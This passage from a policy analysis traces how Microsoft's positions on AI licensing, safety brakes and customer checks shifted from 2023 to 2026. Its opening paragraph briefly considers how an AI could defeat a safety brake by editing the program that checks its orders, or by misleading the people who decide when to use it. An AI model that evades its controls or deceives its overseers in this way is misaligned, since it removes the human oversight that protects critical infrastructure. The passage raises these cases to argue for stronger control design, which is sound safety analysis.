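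The design of the brake therefore matters more than the model's good behaviour in tests. The first brake is weak if the AI can edit the program that checks its orders, and much stronger if it is a switch on separate hardware with passwords the AI cannot obtain. The data-centre brake would add little if the same AI also managed the data centre's software. Even a well-separated switch could fail if the AI misled the people who decide when to use it, so they would need grid measurements that do not pass through the AI.

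Microsoft wanted it to be "provable" that people could remain in control at all times. Engineers can come close to proving that a simple switch works by testing it repeatedly, but they cannot do the same for everything a complex model might attempt, because testing cannot rule out every fault. A regulator would do better to demand strong evidence that the switch works and to assume that the model might fail.

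### Microsoft's interest as a cloud provider

These duties would also affect competition between cloud companies because their cost, like that of model licences, would burden smaller firms most. Microsoft already had systems for screening customers. SIIA objected that the Commerce rule's identity checks could raise costs, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. The bureau proposed letting American resellers adopt a larger provider's identification programme by agreement, which would save them money but make them more dependent on that provider.

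Licensing would also push customers towards licensed clouds, which could bring Microsoft business. Developers of highly capable models could not use an unlicensed cloud, and a utility that ran its grid AI on its own servers would need a licence or have to move the system to a licensed company.

Microsoft tried to limit this advantage. It wrote that a licensed operator need not be a very large cloud company, that developers and infrastructure operators could qualify with their own facilities, and that developers should have a choice of several vendors. The duties would also burden Microsoft, since a regulator could inspect its data centres and restrict an important part of its business. They would not obviously help it against Amazon or Google, which could also afford to comply.

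Smaller cloud companies, and customers who would have paid them lower prices, are the most likely to lose out. Congress could reduce the harm by setting lighter requirements for sites that run only one infrastructure system, and by barring cloud companies from using information from customer checks in their other businesses. Microsoft proposed neither measure in the blueprint.

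## How Microsoft's federal positions changed from 2023 to 2026

Microsoft kept calling for licensing for the rest of 2023. It narrowed the idea in 2024, and in May 2025 Brad Smith warned senators against making AI companies seek approval in advance. In 2026 Smith and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, again supported safety brakes and outside evaluation, but these measures are weaker than a licence.

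### Support through 2023

Microsoft (2023) listed 14 voluntary commitments less than two weeks after OSTP's comment period closed. It promised only to support new rules on licensing and KYC, which others would have to write, but it committed to building safety brakes itself. Any system it built that used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure would be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage. Microsoft also promised to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model, and to have outside experts test the model before release.

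The commitments also suggested more clearly that whichever company dealt directly with a customer should check that customer. In the earlier example of a hospital using a start-up's application, that would be the start-up. Two months later Smith put the duty first on the cloud operator, so Microsoft was still working out the details of a policy it firmly supported.

Smith's Senate testimony that September was Microsoft's strongest endorsement of legislation. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed a framework for an AI law under which an independent oversight body would issue licences, audit companies and follow technical developments. Companies would have to test models before deployment. The framework also covered transparency, children's safety, deepfakes and election interference.

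Smith called it "a strong and positive step" and asked Congress to include safety brakes and the KY3C duties. He said the risks of frontier models were too important, and their possible effects too little known, to leave to self-regulation alone. But he warned that Congress would have to think hard about how licences would affect open models.

He also suggested that countries recognise each other's evaluations, so that an AI system found safe in one could qualify as safe in another. This would save companies from repeating the same tests in every market, much as common aviation standards already let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. But a lax regulator in one country could let a dangerous model into all the others, so the countries would first have to agree on how strict the tests should be.

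In October Microsoft (2023) told the British government, which was preparing its AI Safety Summit, that it supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime". Most of the paper described Microsoft's own practices. Since 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI had run a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed frontier models, including GPT-4, before release, and they had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. The two companies were therefore already doing some of what a licence would require, but privately and for models they wanted to sell.

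### A narrower licence in 2024

The first sign of difficulty was a technical problem that Microsoft (2024) described in February, when it advised NIST on the AI testing guidance required by President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Microsoft wrote that researchers lacked widely recognised methods for showing that a test measured what it was meant to measure. For example, benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory rather than ability. Emergent abilities, which appear unexpectedly, had been Microsoft's main argument for licences, but it called their evaluation "currently anecdotal".

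This was a problem for the blueprint, in which Microsoft had wanted to replace the compute threshold quickly with a capability threshold. A regulator can't fairly refuse a licence because of a test that may not measure the danger. Microsoft asked NIST to define what makes a test valid and to keep a catalogue of valid tests, which a licensing regulator would also have needed.

Microsoft was also cautious about red teaming, which it thought regulators should not require of every company because experts were scarce and a typical exercise led by outside specialists cost $25,000 to $75,000. That is a real expense for a small company but a minor one for a frontier model developer, so cost was a weaker objection to Microsoft's licensing plan than the poor state of the tests.

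The policy itself changed the next month. NTIA had asked how to handle powerful models whose weights anyone can download, and Microsoft (2024) mentioned licensing only as one possible response to certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the appropriate agency decided that a model had such an ability, the developer might face extra duties, such as "licensing of the model or the environment running it".

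In 2023 Microsoft wanted a new regulator to license all frontier models. It later treated licensing as an option rather than a requirement, and only for models with a particular dangerous ability, which existing agencies such as the Department of Energy could define. It also kept the data-centre licence as an option, described as a licence for "the environment".

For other risks, Microsoft preferred voluntary frameworks and international standards. It wanted developers to assess marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can do without it. If the harmful information a model reveals is already on the internet, releasing its weights may add little risk. Microsoft also wrote that directly regulating the development of open-source AI was difficult and would probably hamper research. It thought governments could instead ban harmful uses, such as making sexual images of people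 without their consent, and regulate high-risk ones. IBM had taken a similar position a year earlier, when it opposed Microsoft's licensing proposal.

The comment was about open models, so Microsoft could still have favoured broader licences for closed ones. But its passage on weapons was not limited to open models. Microsoft argued that the possible harm was so great that the right policy might not depend on how widely a developer released the model. The passage is therefore reasonable evidence that Microsoft had softened its position on licensing in general, but not that it opposed licensing.

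Microsoft's enthusiasm for KYC cooled at about the same time, as its April 2024 comment on the Commerce Department's customer rule showed.

### The turn in 2025

President Trump's OSTP began a new consultation in February 2025 for an AI Action Plan. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited suggestions by 15 March for priority actions. One aim was to keep burdensome requirements from holding back private companies. NITRD, the federal computing research office that ran the consultation with OSTP, published 10,068 responses.

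Microsoft's priorities were now mostly about growth. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* describes a summary of Microsoft's comment, in which the company asked for investment in AI infrastructure, training in AI skills and access to data. It wanted faster federal permits for data centres and energy projects, and a stronger electricity grid. It also asked for better protection against AI fraud, attention to cybersecurity, and support for NIST and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers more computing resources. The last two requests continued themes from the blueprint. Axios reported nothing about licences, brakes or KYC.

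On 8 May Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside Altman and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, had called the hearing to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025).

In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) set out three priorities: faster innovation, wider use of AI in the United States, and exports to allies. Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion that fiscal year on AI infrastructure, over half of it in the United States. Smith said the country would need half a million new electricians within a decade. He did not ask for licences, safety brakes or customer checks on AI.

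Smith kept one part of the data-centre plan in his advice on exports. He supported security standards for foreign data centres that received advanced American chips, to stop the chips reaching China, but opposed caps on how many chips countries such as Poland, India and Israel could buy. In 2023 he had also wanted security conditions on data centres in the United States, as part of a licence.

Smith's spoken answers went further than his written testimony. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU with a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency two years earlier, said it would be "disastrous". Smith said lawmakers should take great care to avoid "pre-approval requirements", whether federal or state, because they would slow innovation (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

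A licence is a pre-approval requirement, so this answer was the closest Smith came to reversing Microsoft's 2023 position. He was answering a leading question in a few seconds, after Cruz's time had run out, and he may have had only broad European-style rules in mind. But he made no exception for frontier models, the only models for which he had asked senators to require prior approval 20 months earlier.

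Smith still supported some government involvement. He said the country needed NIST to set standards, while Altman said standards could help but weren't necessary. Smith cited privacy as an example, saying that large American companies now followed European rules at home because Congress had never passed a national privacy law. He thought the United States needed some model of its own for AI to have influence abroad, and he favoured a "lightweight approach". He also agreed that labels on AI-generated images, audio and video would help consumers, which was the aim of the content duty in KY3C, but this time he talked about the industry's own labelling standard and did not ask for a law.

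### State laws

Microsoft seems to have been less explicit about preemption than other companies. Axios listed preemption among the requests that Google and IBM made for the Action Plan. TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws on frontier model development until national standards were in place. Axios did not report a similar request from Microsoft, although a short article about a summary could easily have left one out.

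At the May hearing, Senator Cynthia Lummis asked what would happen if each state regulated AI differently. Altman said it would be "quite bad" and asked for a single light federal framework. Lummis asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody did, including Smith. Smith had already opposed state pre-approval, but he did not ask Congress to override state laws. His opposition to pre-approval does not by itself show that Microsoft wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all.

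### Silence and reversal

The table follows the three proposals through Microsoft's main statements up to the hearing.

| Statement | Licences | Safety brakes | KYC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed, and promised for its own systems | Endorsed |
| Senate testimony, September 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paper for the UK summit, October 2023 | Endorsed | Absent | Absent |
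| Comment to NTIA on open models, March 2024 | Softened | Absent | Absent |
| Comment on the Commerce customer rule, April 2024 | Not the subject | Not the subject | Softened |
| Action Plan comment, March 2025, as summarised by Axios | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Senate testimony, May 2025 | Absent in writing; pre-approval opposed in an answer | Absent in writing | Absent in writing |

The gaps in 2023 and 2024 mean little, because the British government had asked companies about their own safety practices and NTIA had asked about models that people can download and run without becoming anyone's customer.

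Microsoft's silence in March 2025 is more informative, because OSTP had invited suggestions on any priority action and Microsoft could have proposed a narrow licence or a brake for infrastructure. If the summary was accurate, Microsoft no longer considered these priorities, though it would not necessarily have opposed them. Smith's spoken answer came close to opposition, but only on licences.

### Brakes and evaluators in 2026

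By the summer of 2026 the government was reviewing frontier models before release under Executive Order 14409, and Microsoft's complaint had changed. In July Smith described American practice as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", though he accepted that the government had been right to act on Anthropic's model Fable 5.

Smith was now objecting to how the government used its power over frontier models, not to the power itself. This was a considerable shift from his warning about pre-approval a year earlier. His criticism fits the new review well, because a developer cannot prepare for a classified test. Published rules would solve that problem without having to include a licence, since the government could also publish rules for a voluntary review.

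In September Nadella backed the use of outside evaluators. The blueprint had made testing by outside experts one of its licence conditions. With testing alone, a developer could still release a model that an evaluator found could help attack a power grid, unless a law or contract attached consequences to the finding. Nadella's position was in line with the government's demand soon afterwards, through its Super Intelligence Force, that frontier developers hire external safety auditors.

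Microsoft's leaders returned to the idea of a safety brake in October. Nadella urged companies to keep an emergency brake on AI, advice they could follow immediately or ignore. Smith asked governments for global rules that would include brakes and incident reporting.

Smith's request was the closest of the 2026 statements to Microsoft's original programme. Such rules would be binding only if countries wrote them into their own laws, and international cooperation had been one of the three goals of the licensing regime. But brakes and incident reports mostly help after something has started to go wrong, whereas a licence applies before release. A government could adopt everything Smith and Nadella suggested in these months without creating a licensing regime.

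### Why Microsoft changed its position

In his written testimony of 2025, Smith did not mention his earlier support for licences or explain why he had dropped it. Outsiders have to infer the reasons from the timing and from Microsoft's interests.

The change of administration could explain the timing of Microsoft's 2025 turn. Axios (2025) reported that the mood in Congress had shifted dramatically towards little or no regulation since Altman's first appearance. Microsoft wanted faster permits and looser limits on chip exports, and it had little to gain from pressing for a licence that the president and the committee chairman opposed. Insurance Journal's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) reported that the company also stood to gain from the finished Action Plan, which told the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, to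 review investigations begun under Biden. This gave Microsoft a reason to stay on good terms with the White House, but it is not evidence that the company changed its policy in exchange for anything.

Microsoft first softened its position in March 2024, when it described licensing as only a possibility. That was ten months before Trump took office, so the new administration cannot explain the change. It does help explain Microsoft's position in 2026, because once the government had started to review frontier models, Microsoft could talk about brakes and evaluators without opposing the president.

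In 2025, Smith emphasised competition with China. He told senators that about 18% of the world's people live in China and 4% in the United States, and that the winner would be the country whose technology the other 78% adopted. He thought the first supplier in a market would be hard to replace, as Huawei had shown in telecommunications. On this view, American companies could permanently lose customers with each month they spent waiting for approval.

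Smith had already made part of this argument in his 2023 testimony. He said that countries gain most by adopting a technology quickly, and noted that the Dutch and English benefited more from the printing press than Germany, where it was invented. He presented this as compatible with licences, and also argued that regulation would help keep frontier models away from adversaries. Competition with China can therefore be a reason for licences as well as against them. It explains the change only if Smith had come to worry more about delay than about theft or misuse, as his 2025 testimony suggests he had.

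Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is a less convincing explanation. Microsoft endorsed licences just after Altman did in 2023, and Smith opposed pre-approval moments after Altman did in 2025. That timing would fit if Microsoft were following its partner, whose models it still relied on for most of its Copilot assistants. But *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood. Smith had the same incentives, so the two could have moved together without either following the other. If the partnership had been loosening, one would expect their positions to drift apart, but at the hearing they differed only slightly, over NIST.

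Microsoft's development of its own models may have increasingly influenced its position. In July 2023 it wrote about highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future". By March 2024 it was citing its own small language model, Phi-2, as evidence that small models could outperform much larger ones, and in 2025 Smith named Microsoft among the developers of foundation models. A developer has more to lose from licences than a company that mainly distributes another firm's models. But Phi-2 was far too small to need a licence under the blueprint, and Microsoft had supported licences in 2023 while expecting to train larger models. Its data centres would have needed licences whether or not it developed models.

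The testing problem that Microsoft described to NIST is also a plausible reason for the change, and it came before both the narrower licence and the change of president. If nobody could reliably measure most dangerous abilities, it made sense to keep licences for the few grave enough to justify acting on poor evidence. This explains Microsoft's March 2024 position well, but not Smith's broad warning against pre-approval in 2025, which politics and competition with China explain better.
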